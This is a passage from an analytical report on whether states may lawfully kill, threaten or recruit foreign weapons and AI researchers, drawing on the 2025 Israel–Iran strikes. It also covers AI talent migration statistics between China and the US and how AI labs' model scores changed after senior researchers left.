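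Israel's foreign ministry offered two justifications for the June 2025 attack in a paper printed in JUSTICE (2026). The first was that Iran's nuclear program posed an imminent threat to Israel's existence. According to ReliefWeb, UN human rights experts rejected this kind of argument because they think the UN Charter rules out preventive force against alleged nuclear proliferation. The second was that Israel and Iran had already been in an armed conflict for years. The Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* treats this as the more viable argument. Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, doubts it in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) because the two countries had not exchanged fire for more than six months.

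Choosing lawful targets doesn't make an illegally started war legal, according to a Just Security article on strikes against Iran's leaders. A killing is therefore lawful only if the state has the right to use force at all and the victim is someone it may attack.

A rival that trains a powerful AI model has not attacked anyone. A state could argue that it must act before the model makes defence impossible, but it would still need good evidence that the rival meant to attack, and fear of losing a race is not such evidence.

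### Which scientists a state may attack in war

An army may attack enemy soldiers even when they are asleep, unarmed or retreating, as *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing* (2010) explains. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at the US Military Academy, applies this rule to scientists who belong to the armed forces. They are lawful targets at any time, whatever their duties, unless they have surrendered or are out of action.

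An army may not attack civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they do so. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published three conditions for direct participation, all of which must hold:

- The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and things that the law protects.
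- The act, or a specific military operation of which it is an essential part, causes that harm directly.
- The purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

Lawyers disagree mostly about what "directly" means. The Red Cross thinks the harm must follow in a single step, and it lists scientific research and weapons design among the activities that usually do not meet this test. On this view an arms factory is a lawful target but its workers are not, although they may die in a lawful attack on the building. The same would apply to engineers inside a data center that runs military systems. Schmitt asks instead whether the person is indispensable to using force against the enemy. He also quotes a rule of thumb from the late Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, that civilians might be lawful targets if their government excused them from military service because they were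 worth more to the war effort in their jobs. Parks's main example was a scientist in a key post in a vital weapons program.

The Red Cross consulted experts for several years, and scholars now disagree about what those experts thought. Dumont and Budelmann, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), describe an overwhelming consensus that scientists do not take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt, who attended the meetings, remembers a fair amount of support for treating some weapons as special cases. According to a footnote in the Red Cross guidance, the experts generally thought scientists were protected, but some had doubts about people of exceptional and possibly decisive value, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Most of the experts seem to have favoured protection, but calling the consensus overwhelming overstates their agreement.

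Neither the Red Cross nor Schmitt was writing about AI companies, so the last row of this table is an inference from their reasoning.

| Researcher | Position in war on the Red Cross's reading | Position in war on Schmitt's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons scientist in the armed forces | Lawful target at any time | Lawful target at any time |
| Civilian weapons scientist | Protected, unless the work is part of a specific military operation | Depends on how vital the person is and how advanced the weapon is |
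| Civilian AI researcher at a private company | Protected | Protected, unless the work is meant for a weapon that matters a great deal to the war |

Many steps separate a training run from an attack, so ordinary AI research fails the Red Cross's test of directness. It also fails Schmitt's test, which requires scientists to do the research in order to produce or use a weapon. It isn't enough that an army later finds the results useful. An engineer who helped to operate an AI system during a battle could be a lawful target, and AI researchers drafted into the army would be lawful targets in any war it fought.

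### How lawyers judged the strikes of June 2025

Israel's foreign ministry claims in JUSTICE that some of the dead scientists belonged to Iran's armed forces. It claims that the civilians, who worked for the defence research organisation SPND, had exceptional expertise and were using it to deploy nuclear weapons against Israel, with a "pivotal effect" on the conflict. This wording is close to the Red Cross's footnote.

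Even if the footnote is good law, the argument works only if Iran was building a bomb. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* quotes D'Alessandra, who considered the strikes lawful if Iran was actively pursuing a weapon and the scientists' work was essential to it, and unlawful otherwise. The news agency UNB reported that American intelligence assessments suggested Iran was not actively building one. Schmitt leaned towards calling the strikes lawful, but he assumed for the sake of analysis that the scientists were important to developing a bomb quickly, and he stressed that he lacked the facts.

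Zwanenburg thought the killings seemed to violate the law of war, and a UN fact-finding mission reached a similar view, according to ReliefWeb. Dumont and Budelmann called any deliberate killing of the scientists a war crime. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, used the words "unlawful killing", Iran International reported. For the civilian scientists, the case that the strikes were lawful looks weaker, because it depends on both a reading of the law that most experts seem to reject and a disputed claim about what Iran was doing.

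Israel attacked several of the scientists at home. On a strict reading of the law, civilians who take part in hostilities regain protection when they stop, so a scientist would be protected while asleep even if the same scientist was not protected at work. Schmitt and other experts with military experience rejected that reading for people who assemble roadside bombs.

The scientists' relatives and neighbours were civilians under any interpretation of the law. An attacker must take precautions to spare such people, and must not attack if it expects the harm to them to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five strikes aimed at scientists. One of these strikes killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Another hit the home of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, who was out, and killed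 his 17-year-old son.

How long a killing delays a program therefore matters legally as well as strategically. The military advantage is large if one scientist's death would set back a nuclear weapon by years, but if a colleague could take over within weeks, the advantage can hardly justify the deaths of ten neighbours. The legal test is based on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, but the evidence from earlier killings should have made anyone doubt that the advantage would be large.

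### The American ban on assassination

American presidents have banned assassination since 1976, after a Senate inquiry exposed CIA plots against foreign leaders. The current ban is in Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. It forbids anyone working for or on behalf of the US government to engage in assassination or conspire to do so. It also forbids intelligence agencies to take part in anything the order prohibits or to ask anyone else to do it. This would matter if the CIA knowingly helped Israel choose which scientists to kill.

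The order doesn't define assassination. Parks concluded in a 1989 memorandum that its ban did not cover lawful killing in war or self-defense, so the order adds little to the rules above. It does bar American officials from ordering the death of a foreign AI researcher in peacetime, but a president could rewrite or revoke it without asking Congress.

### Whether a few deaths could prevent many

The simplest moral argument for killing a weapons scientist is that a few deaths might prevent many more. Suppose killing ten scientists lowers the chance of a nuclear war that would kill a million people by one in 10,000. On average, ten people die and 100 are saved. But if the killings also anger the rival enough to raise the chance of war by two in 10,000, the net result is an average of 100 more deaths from war, in addition to the ten scientists. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, and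 the evidence from Iran doesn't show which effect is larger.

A supporter could reply that governments can't wait for certainty when their country might be destroyed. Tobey (2020), in *Overview*, an update of the 2012 article, predicts that governments in this position will nearly always prefer doing something to doing nothing, but does not offer this as a defence. Fear of a catastrophe is a poor guide when acting could also cause one, and the Americans who nearly shot Heisenberg feared a bomb that Germany was nowhere near building.

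A different argument rests on responsibility. *Assassination*, a 2014 article in *Law and Philosophy*, points out that contemporary just war theories remove some immunity from civilians who are responsible for unjust threats, and suggests that weapons scientists may sometimes be among them. Garren partly agrees, and thinks it is reasonable to say that Robert Oppenheimer took a direct part in the Second World War.

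One objection to killing a weapons scientist in peacetime is that the scientist hasn't hurt anyone yet, and politicians will decide whether to use the weapon. One possible reply is that people who knowingly help prepare a crime already share responsibility for it, and that killing a designer is pointless once the bomb exists. The reply seems right about responsibility, but countries normally put people accused of preparing crimes on trial, where they can show that the accusation is false, and a scientist whom a foreign agency has misidentified doesn't get that chance.

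Some people see assassination as a milder alternative to war. Garren considers a version of this argument based on the work of the philosopher Michael Walzer, who would sometimes allow blockades and no-fly zones when war itself would be wrong. Such measures can kill many people, so by this argument five assassinations should be allowed too. Garren answers that a state can't excuse a harm by pointing to a worse one that it had no right to inflict either. This is a good answer, but Garren also uses it to rule out sanctions, a conclusion few people would accept.

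Garren then asks why a state that kills scientists to frighten their colleagues shouldn't also kill scientists' spouses and children, or students who plan to enter the field, since that might frighten the colleagues even more. A defender of assassination can reply that only the scientists are responsible for the weapon. That reply works if the aim is to stop people who are building it, but it doesn't justify killing to spread fear, or the deaths of family members when the attacker chooses to strike at home.

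The hardest cases involve research with many uses. Garren gives the example of a biologist who studies a lethal disease for peaceful reasons, but whose work someone could quickly turn into a weapon. Garren would allow a state to monitor the biologist but not to kill them. Most AI research is like this, since the same model can help design a drug or plan a cyberattack, and the person who trained it may not know who will use it.

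Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone might reply that the researchers' intentions don't matter, just as they wouldn't if a person were about to set off a bomb by accident. But a state racing to build the same technology can't consistently make this argument, because if the danger comes from the technology itself, its own researchers are creating it too.

### Threats and offers

Unlike a job offer, a threat leaves a researcher worse off for refusing, and adding money or a visa doesn't turn it into an offer. By this test, the "defect or die" choice the CIA reportedly gave scientists was a threat if they had reason to think that refusing put them in danger. Offering a researcher twice the pay and visas for the whole family is not a threat, however hard it is to turn down.

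Warnings are less clear-cut. Israel's threats to Iranian scientists in June 2025 potentially extended to their families, according to Daily Alert's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the Iran War*. If an army may lawfully attack someone, warning them first is better than attacking without notice. That doesn't justify threats against families, because an army may never target a scientist's child. Such threats are also especially cruel because the child can't escape the danger by changing jobs.

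### Do such killings put the attacker's own scientists at risk?

Tobey warned of retaliation, which could take the form of attacks on the attacker's own scientists. He also thought the world would become more dangerous if every country felt entitled to kill foreigners who strengthen another country's military.

There is some evidence of retaliation. After the early killings in Iran, Yoram Cohen, the head of Israel's Shin Bet security service, said that Iran was trying to hit Israeli targets around the world to deter Israel from attacking another scientist, according to The Forward's *After Scientist Killings, Iran Aims To Strike Back*. After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020, Israel reportedly warned former scientists at its Dimona reactor to be more careful, Crisis Group noted.

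Tamari, Fox and colleagues report in *Indictment* that Israeli prosecutors charged seven young men with plotting, under Iranian direction, to murder a nuclear scientist at the Weizmann Institute. In a separate case, prosecutors accused a man of following an Israeli nuclear scientist whom Iranian agents had allegedly told him to kill, according to The Jerusalem Post. An Iranian missile then hit the institute in June 2025, days after Israel began killing Iran's scientists, according to Manila Bulletin's *Iranian missile strikes Israel's crown jewel of science* (2025).

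This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Neither alleged plot succeeded, and both accounts come from Israeli authorities. Iran had other reasons to attack Israel, and StratNews Global reports that it has not said whether it meant to hit the institute. Still, Iranian agents who wanted to kill an Israeli had many easier targets than a nuclear scientist, so choosing one looks like an attempt to retaliate in kind.

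Retaliation can also fall on people with no connection to the original killings. On March 31, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American companies as possible targets, accusing technology and AI firms of helping with assassinations (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, 2026). The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Guards threatened to destroy company facilities for every further assassination and advised employees to leave their workplaces at once (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens*). This wartime threat concerned assassinations in general, but the Guards meant it to scare AI company staff, among others.

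The evidence that other countries copy the tactic is weaker. Jordan and Whitlark, writing in Inkstick, found that at least four countries had targeted nuclear scientists since 1944: the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union. If such attacks readily led other countries to copy them, the list should be longer after 80 years. However, attackers used to hide their role, whereas in 2025 Israel claimed responsibility at once and later published a legal defence that any government can use. Krzyzaniak (2020), in *Four ways the killing of Iran’s nuclear scientist will undercut US national security*, had warned that treating such killings as acceptable would put American officials at greater risk.

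If the possible military uses of a model made a Chinese engineer a lawful target, engineers at American companies that sell models to the Pentagon would be lawful targets too. The United States would have to protect thousands of AI researchers who live in ordinary houses and work in ordinary offices, whereas Israel has to protect a fairly small number of nuclear scientists.

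## Counts of researchers: where top AI talent trains, works and moves

By one widely used count, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. China has overtaken the United States as the country where the largest share of them work. Most Chinese researchers who settled in America have stayed there, but a growing share of later researchers never leave China. A Chinese company that lost some of its staff would therefore have many more people to hire from than a few years ago, and fewer of them would have any tie to the United States.

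### How to count researchers

Analysts usually start with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They record where each author took a first degree, went to graduate school and works now, and use the country of the first degree as a stand-in for origin. Someone with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and a job at Google counts as a Chinese researcher working in the United States. The method misclassifies some people. For example, a Chinese citizen who took a first degree in California counts as American.

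The think tank MacroPolo did this for the 2019 conference in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) and for the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang did the same for the 2025 conference in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026).

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
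| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Authors working in the United States | Nearly 60% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The share of authors working in China rose by about 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Roughly half of that rise came from growth in the share of authors who took their first degree in China, and the other half from a larger share of those graduates working there. If the share of those graduates working in China had stayed at 57 percent, the United States would probably still be a few points ahead, because most Chinese researchers who work abroad are in the United States.

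Some of the change may come from how Ma and Yang chose their sample. The 2022 edition used a fairly small random sample, whereas the new one covers more than 10,000 people, or 40 percent of all authors. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that these are authors who have entered their full career histories on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions. A sample this large almost removes the role of chance, but it can still be biased if some groups fill in their profiles more carefully than others. For example, students at Chinese universities might be more diligent about this than engineers at Google, and the 2025 figures would then exaggerate China's share.

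A separate analysis by The Economist found that half of the researchers at the 2025 conference had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. That is six or seven points below Ma and Yang's figure, which gives some idea of how much the method matters, but the trend is the same. Nine of the ten universities where the most authors had earned their first degree were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4 percent of authors and MIT, the leading American university, for 1 percent, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article by Ma.

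China also leads in paper counts from another large AI conference. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that the United States accounts for about 32 percent of the papers, and mainland China and Hong Kong together for more than half. China's lead in published research therefore looks real, though the exact percentages aren't reliable.

### What "30 to 1" measures

In October 2026 The New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". The Straits Times reprinted the article, and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described that one researcher as moving from the United States to China. A reader could easily conclude that 30 Chinese researchers move to the United States for every one who returns.

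The figure comes from Ma and Yang, who compared the number of people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States with the number of people with an American first degree who work in China. The first group was 30 times as large as the second, down from 46 times in 2022. The ratio doesn't show how many people moved in 2025, because it counts everyone in each group at one moment, including some who moved decades ago.

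The ratio also leaves out the people an American official would probably worry about most. A researcher who earned a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in the United States, then went home, is a Chinese-origin researcher working in China and so is counted on neither side of it. If a thousand such people returned, the ratio would fall only because fewer Chinese researchers would be left in America.

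The second group is also tiny. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Ma and Yang found that this share rose by four points by 2025, which would make it about 42 percent, or around 1,500 people in their sample. A ratio of 30 to 1 implies that only about 50 people with American first degrees were working in China. Some of those were probably Chinese citizens who had gone to college in America and then returned. If another 25 people with American first degrees moved to China, the ratio would drop to 20 to 1 without noticeably changing either country's AI research.

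Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These are almost certainly cumulative totals rather than one year's migration, because subtracting the number of authors who took a first degree in each country from the number who work there gives nearly the same figures. China's net loss is therefore the number of researchers who ever left and are still abroad, minus the hundred or so foreigners who work in China.

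### Why most stay in America while fewer leave China

In MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from China and were doing research at American institutions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions six years later. Ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

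This result came after years of visa delays, travel restrictions and prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists, many of which failed. It is still almost the same as MacroPolo's older finding that 88 percent of Chinese researchers who finished graduate school in the United States stayed there to work.

Sheehan and Zhuang's percentage describes a different group from Ma and Yang's finding that 69 percent of Chinese-origin authors now work in China, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who had already reached the United States, while Ma and Yang started with everyone who had a Chinese first degree, including those who never went abroad.

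Suppose that 60 of every 100 promising graduates in China used to leave for the United States and 87 percent of those who left stayed there, or about 52 people. If only 30 leave now and 87 percent of them stay, the United States gets about 26, half as many as before, even though the stay rate hasn't changed.

The number of Chinese AI researchers in America can still grow if China produces enough graduates. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, and a larger share of the authors came from China. Chinese researchers in the United States fell from about 18 to 14 percent of all authors, but their number probably rose. They also became a larger part of the American AI workforce, because everyone else working in America fell even faster as a share of all authors.

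The 87 percent comes from a sample of 100, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 79 and 92 percent. The sample also leaves out anyone who had gone home before 2019, and some people in it may not have left yet. The *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage data project by Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective that tracks people by the year of their doctorate, suggests that researchers who return to China tend to do so seven to ten years after finishing it. Some of the 100 were probably still students in 2019, so a follow-up in 2029 might find fewer of them in America.

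The rate also gives every researcher the same weight, so it can't show when one departure matters more to a rival than many ordinary ones, as Qian Xuesen's expulsion did in 1955. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the ten who went to China tended to be very high-impact. Two founded companies, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at technology giants, and five became professors at top universities.

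Very few researchers move in the opposite direction. About 89 percent of authors with first degrees from the United States work there, compared with 77 percent for South Korea and 60 percent for Europe. A Chinese company trying to poach from an American one would probably do best with Chinese researchers who already have reasons to go home.

More recent changes may not show up in any of these numbers. According to IANS, experts warn that most of the authors decided where to study or work several years ago, before the latest American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding. Doctorates take years, so a sudden fall in the number of Chinese students arriving in 2026 might not affect the American workforce much until about 2030.

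### How much DeepSeek depended on American training

DeepSeek is a good test of how much a Chinese frontier company has depended on American universities, because its main technical papers list many authors. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025), Johnston and Zegart traced the affiliations of the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university institute that collaborated on the study. Only 24 percent had any tie to the United States, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year there.

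That weakens Frazier's suggestion that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by making it hard for about 50 American-trained researchers to go home. By these figures, more than 30 of them had spent only one year in America, and about 20 had stayed longer. A year there can be valuable, but the one-year group did most of their training in China.

In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added two more papers, including the one for DeepSeek's V4 model, and brought the list to 356 people. Johnston and Zegart knew the affiliations of 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty of the 356 had an American affiliation at some point, but only 13 had spent five years or more in the United States.

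DeepSeek's core researchers look more international than the rest. Of the 31 people who coauthored all seven papers, only ten have worked or studied solely at Chinese institutions. The other 21 have been abroad, though not necessarily in the United States, or have gaps in their records. The 80 people with American affiliations were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. This may partly reflect age, since older researchers have had more time to travel and collect citations. A few very famous papers can also raise an average a lot.

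Citations are also a poor measure of skill here because an author's count can rise with the company's success, even if that author contributed little. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in 2025 and 681 a year later, an increase Johnston and Zegart partly attribute to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's own papers.

American training probably helped DeepSeek, perhaps its core team most of all. But so many of its researchers trained in China that the company probably could have existed without American training. American influence may also have reached DeepSeek mainly through papers and code, which counts of affiliations don't measure.

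Johnston and Zegart also found that 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Differences in how the two studies chose people help explain why this seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's result. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so most of its authors were likely to be people who wanted to live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang chose people who were working in America, which biases their result in the opposite direction. Measuring how many Chinese students return would require following all those who start a doctorate in the United States in a given year, wherever they go afterwards.

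### Frontier companies don't look like NeurIPS

All the national counts rely on published papers, and the most advanced companies don't publish much of what they know. Google had the most top researchers of any institution in 2022, and Peking University had the most in 2025. Chinese universities have clearly improved, but the change may also reflect companies' growing secrecy. The counts can also miss engineers who keep training runs going on tens of thousands of chips, who might never write a conference paper but could be much harder to replace than researchers who publish often.

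The little public data on individual companies suggests that their staff differ a lot from NeurIPS authors and from each other. About 42 percent of NeurIPS authors in the United States have a first degree from China. The Economist found that only 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese university, while 凤凰网 reported, based on a leaked list, that half of the initial team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China.

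These differences matter to a state that might frighten its own immigrant researchers while trying to hurt a rival, because the same measure could slow two American companies by very different amounts. In the labour and compute formula, with *a* at 0.4 and all researchers equally productive, losing 15 percent of researchers slows a program by 6 percent, or about three weeks a year. Losing half slows it by 24 percent, or almost three months a year.

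In 2020, MacroPolo did a similar exercise for the whole United States, using 2019 figures. It calculated that if every researcher of Chinese origin had to return to China, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top researchers and China would more than double its own number. On the 2025 figures, the United States would lose about 42 percent, and China's number would grow by only about a third because it already has so many.

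### Who counts as "top"

The ranking also depends on how "top" is defined. Digital Science, a research data company, counts about 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. Among NeurIPS authors, China's lead is much smaller, at 41 percent to 34 percent. MacroPolo, which regarded NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 percent of the field, found that in 2022 far more of the top 2 percent worked in the United States than in any other country.

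The same pattern appeared in papers from the 2018 conference, where MacroPolo (2019) estimated that Chinese-born researchers produced about 9 percent of the most elite work but about 25 percent of a broader selection. Much has changed since, and China may no longer be so far behind at the very top. But if researchers differ greatly in talent, as some models of research suggest, a country's share of the best few hundred could matter more than its share of the other 25,000.

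NeurIPS has also become less exclusive, in that it accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Carnegie calls NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but the 2025 conference had 25,677 of them. Papers have more than four authors on average, and counting authors gives a student who ran one experiment the same weight as the person who had the idea.

### Could a company replace the people it loses?

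The counts are most useful for judging how many candidates a program could choose from. If the authors whom Ma and Yang could not trace resemble the others, over 10,000 people working in China had a paper at the 2025 conference. That is nearly 30 times the total number of people named on DeepSeek's main papers.

China has so many AI researchers that a state would struggle to deplete the supply by recruiting them. It would have to attract about 1,000 of these authors to reduce their number by a tenth. Even if every Chinese program then lost a tenth of its researchers and replaced none of them, the formula implies that their research would slow by only about 4 percent. The effect might not last long, because China is educating new researchers quickly. The *China AI Atlas* shows that the number of Chinese AI researchers finishing doctorates each year grew almost eightfold between 2015 and 2023,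 and that 79 percent of those who earned their doctorates in China now work there.

For most jobs, a Chinese company should be able to find someone capable fairly soon, though other companies will want the same people. Jobs that require experience of large training runs should be harder to fill. A NeurIPS paper shows that someone can do good research, often with a few chips and within a few months, but not that they can rescue a run that has gone wrong after three weeks. Only a few Chinese companies train models at that scale, so a replacement with the right experience would probably have to come from a direct competitor or from the company's own junior staff.

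Even the DeepSeek study cannot identify such people. The 31 authors who appear on every paper have been there throughout and must know a lot about how the company works, but some of them may have colleagues who could easily take over. An engineer who appears on only one paper may be the only person who understands some vital piece of software. Managers at DeepSeek might know who would be hard to replace, though even they could be surprised when somebody leaves.

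## Company cases: what happened when AI labs lost leading researchers

AI companies have lost enough senior researchers since 2024 that we can check how their later models turned out. In most cases, the company's models kept improving about as fast as its rivals' models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell behind as its other founders left, but it had many other problems at the time. The available measurements would not detect a delay of a month or two, which is roughly the delay that the labour and compute formula predicts when a program loses a few leading researchers.

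### How many people a frontier program depends on

Companies publish few staff figures, but lists of contributors suggest that a few dozen people work on nearly everything important. OpenAI credited 24 people with monitoring GPT-4's main training run. At DeepSeek, the 31 people who worked on all seven main papers make up about 9 percent of the authors. A reasonable guess is that a frontier program has between 20 and 100 people whose departure would cause immediate trouble, among hundreds or thousands of staff.

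A company may need its leading researchers even less than that suggests. xAI lost more than 60 people, including every founder except Musk, and kept releasing models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the competition for talent as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" will make the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence. But he also thought "many thousands of people" were capable of making them (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). Both can be true if nobody knows in advance which of the thousands will succeed. In that case, a state that wanted to remove the handful would, like the companies trying to hire them, not know who they were.

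### What a $300 million offer shows

Meta's offers to elite researchers reportedly reached more than $300 million over four years (Fortune, 2025). Google paid over $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models, and to hire part of the team at the startup Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

These prices reflect what a researcher is worth to the company making the offer. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on compute for research, and a new hire finds ways to get 0.5 percent more out of it. That is worth $100 million a year. At a lab with a tenth of the compute, the same discovery would be worth $10 million a year. A company may also hope a famous hire will attract others, or want to learn what a rival is working on.

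The old employer may lose far less than the rival pays if a colleague can take over the researcher's work. Whether the employer matches the offer is a better clue to its loss, since a company that declines to match a $300 million offer presumably expects to lose less than that by letting the researcher leave. But this clue is also unreliable, because matching one offer may force a company to raise everyone else's pay, and some people want to leave for reasons other than money.

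Share prices are no better as a guide. Asianet Newsable reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was trading 6 percent lower in June 2026 after Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced within days of each other that they were leaving. For a company of Alphabet's size, that is well over $100 billion, more than two people's work could plausibly be worth. Investors probably saw the departures as a sign of wider trouble at Google, and other news may have affected the price too.

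### Comparing models before and after

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. The table uses scores up to mid-August 2026 and compares each model with the best one any company had released by then.

| Company and event | Earlier model | Points behind the best | Later model | Points behind the best |
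| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI loses senior leaders, 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | 0 | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 0 |
| OpenAI loses staff to Meta, 2025 | o3-pro, June 2025 (147.5) | 0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 0 |
| Meta hires from rivals, 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 (133.0) | 11.6 | Muse Spark, April 2026 (152.6) | 6.0 |
| xAI loses its remaining founders, by March 2026 | Grok 4, July 2025 (146.9) | 0.6 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 (156.2) | 6.3 |
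| Alibaba's Qwen team loses its leaders, early 2026 | Qwen 3.5 Plus, February 2026 (147.2) | 9.0 | Qwen 3.8 Max, August 2026 (156.4) | 6.1 |
| Google DeepMind loses senior researchers, mid-2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 (154.6) | 1.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 (157.1) | 5.4 |

Recent scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, so a change of less than three points in a company's position (two and a half months of progress) could be chance. The scores can therefore only rule out delays much longer than the month or two that the formula predicts.

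### OpenAI kept its lead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and chief research officer, Bob McGrew, announced their departures that September. In December OpenAI released o1, which scored 14 points more than GPT-4o had in May. o1 held the top score for a little over three months, longer than any other model except GPT-4, according to Epoch AI.

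OpenAI must have done much of the research behind o1 before these people left, so o1's success is weak evidence that they were replaceable. The following year is a better test. OpenAI had the highest score for all but a few weeks until November 2025, 14 months after Murati and McGrew announced they were leaving.

By then OpenAI had also lost staff to Meta, which was hiring for a new superintelligence team. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief at the time, told colleagues it felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something", Fortune reported. According to Goodwin's *Culture and Capital Collide in the AI Talent Race*, Altman insisted that Meta hadn't got OpenAI's best people, though he would probably have told his remaining staff that whether or not it was true.

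Either way, the losses had no visible effect. OpenAI set six of the eight new records on Epoch's index between August 2025 and June 2026. Its best score rose by 14 points between June 2025 and June 2026, compared with 19 the year before. However, the earlier year included the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and growth in the best score from any company slowed by nearly as much.

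### Meta gained, but slowly

Meta's hiring drive also provides evidence about what a company gains by paying to recruit researchers. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was 11.6 points behind the best model. Epoch's data include no other new Meta model until Muse Spark a year later, which was six points behind. Over that year, Meta's score rose by almost 20 points and the best score rose by 14.

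The new staff probably deserve only some of the credit. Llama 4 was an unusually bad model for Meta, since its predecessor, Llama 3.1, had been only one point behind the best model when it came out in July 2024. Llama 4 also lacked the step-by-step reasoning that was raising other companies' scores, and DeepSeek had already published a method for it. Meta could have closed much of the gap just by adopting that method. It was also spending enormous sums on data centers.

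Meta then stopped catching up. In August 2026, Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 points behind the best model. One of the most expensive hiring drives in the industry's history took about nine months to produce a model. Meta ended up roughly five months closer to the lead, and the hiring was only one of several possible causes. This is discouraging for a state that wants quick results from recruiting, although Meta had to rebuild its whole effort and a well-run lab might use new people faster.

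Departing researchers can also create a new competitor. Murati later founded the startup Thinking Machines, which released two Inkling models in July 2026. The better one scored 150.2, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 had eleven months earlier. Thinking Machines has also lost senior people, including Barret Zoph, who had come from OpenAI, but it had no earlier model in the index to compare Inkling with.

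### xAI fell behind

Musk started xAI with eleven other founders. The Decoder (2026) reported that five of them had left by early February 2026 and that a sixth, Jimmy Ba, announced his departure on February 10. According to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), all eleven had reportedly gone by March 28, including Manuel Kroiss, who led the pretraining team. More than 50 other researchers and engineers working on xAI's Grok models also left after Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reported that some went to Meta and Thinking Machines.

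xAI shows the clearest sign of a slowdown of these companies. Grok 4 almost matched the best model in July 2025. Grok 4.20 was 4.1 points behind the best model a week after Ba's announcement, and a beta version of Grok 4.3 was 9.4 points behind in April. By August the gap had narrowed to 6.3 points, but xAI was still about five months further behind the leader than it had been in July 2025.

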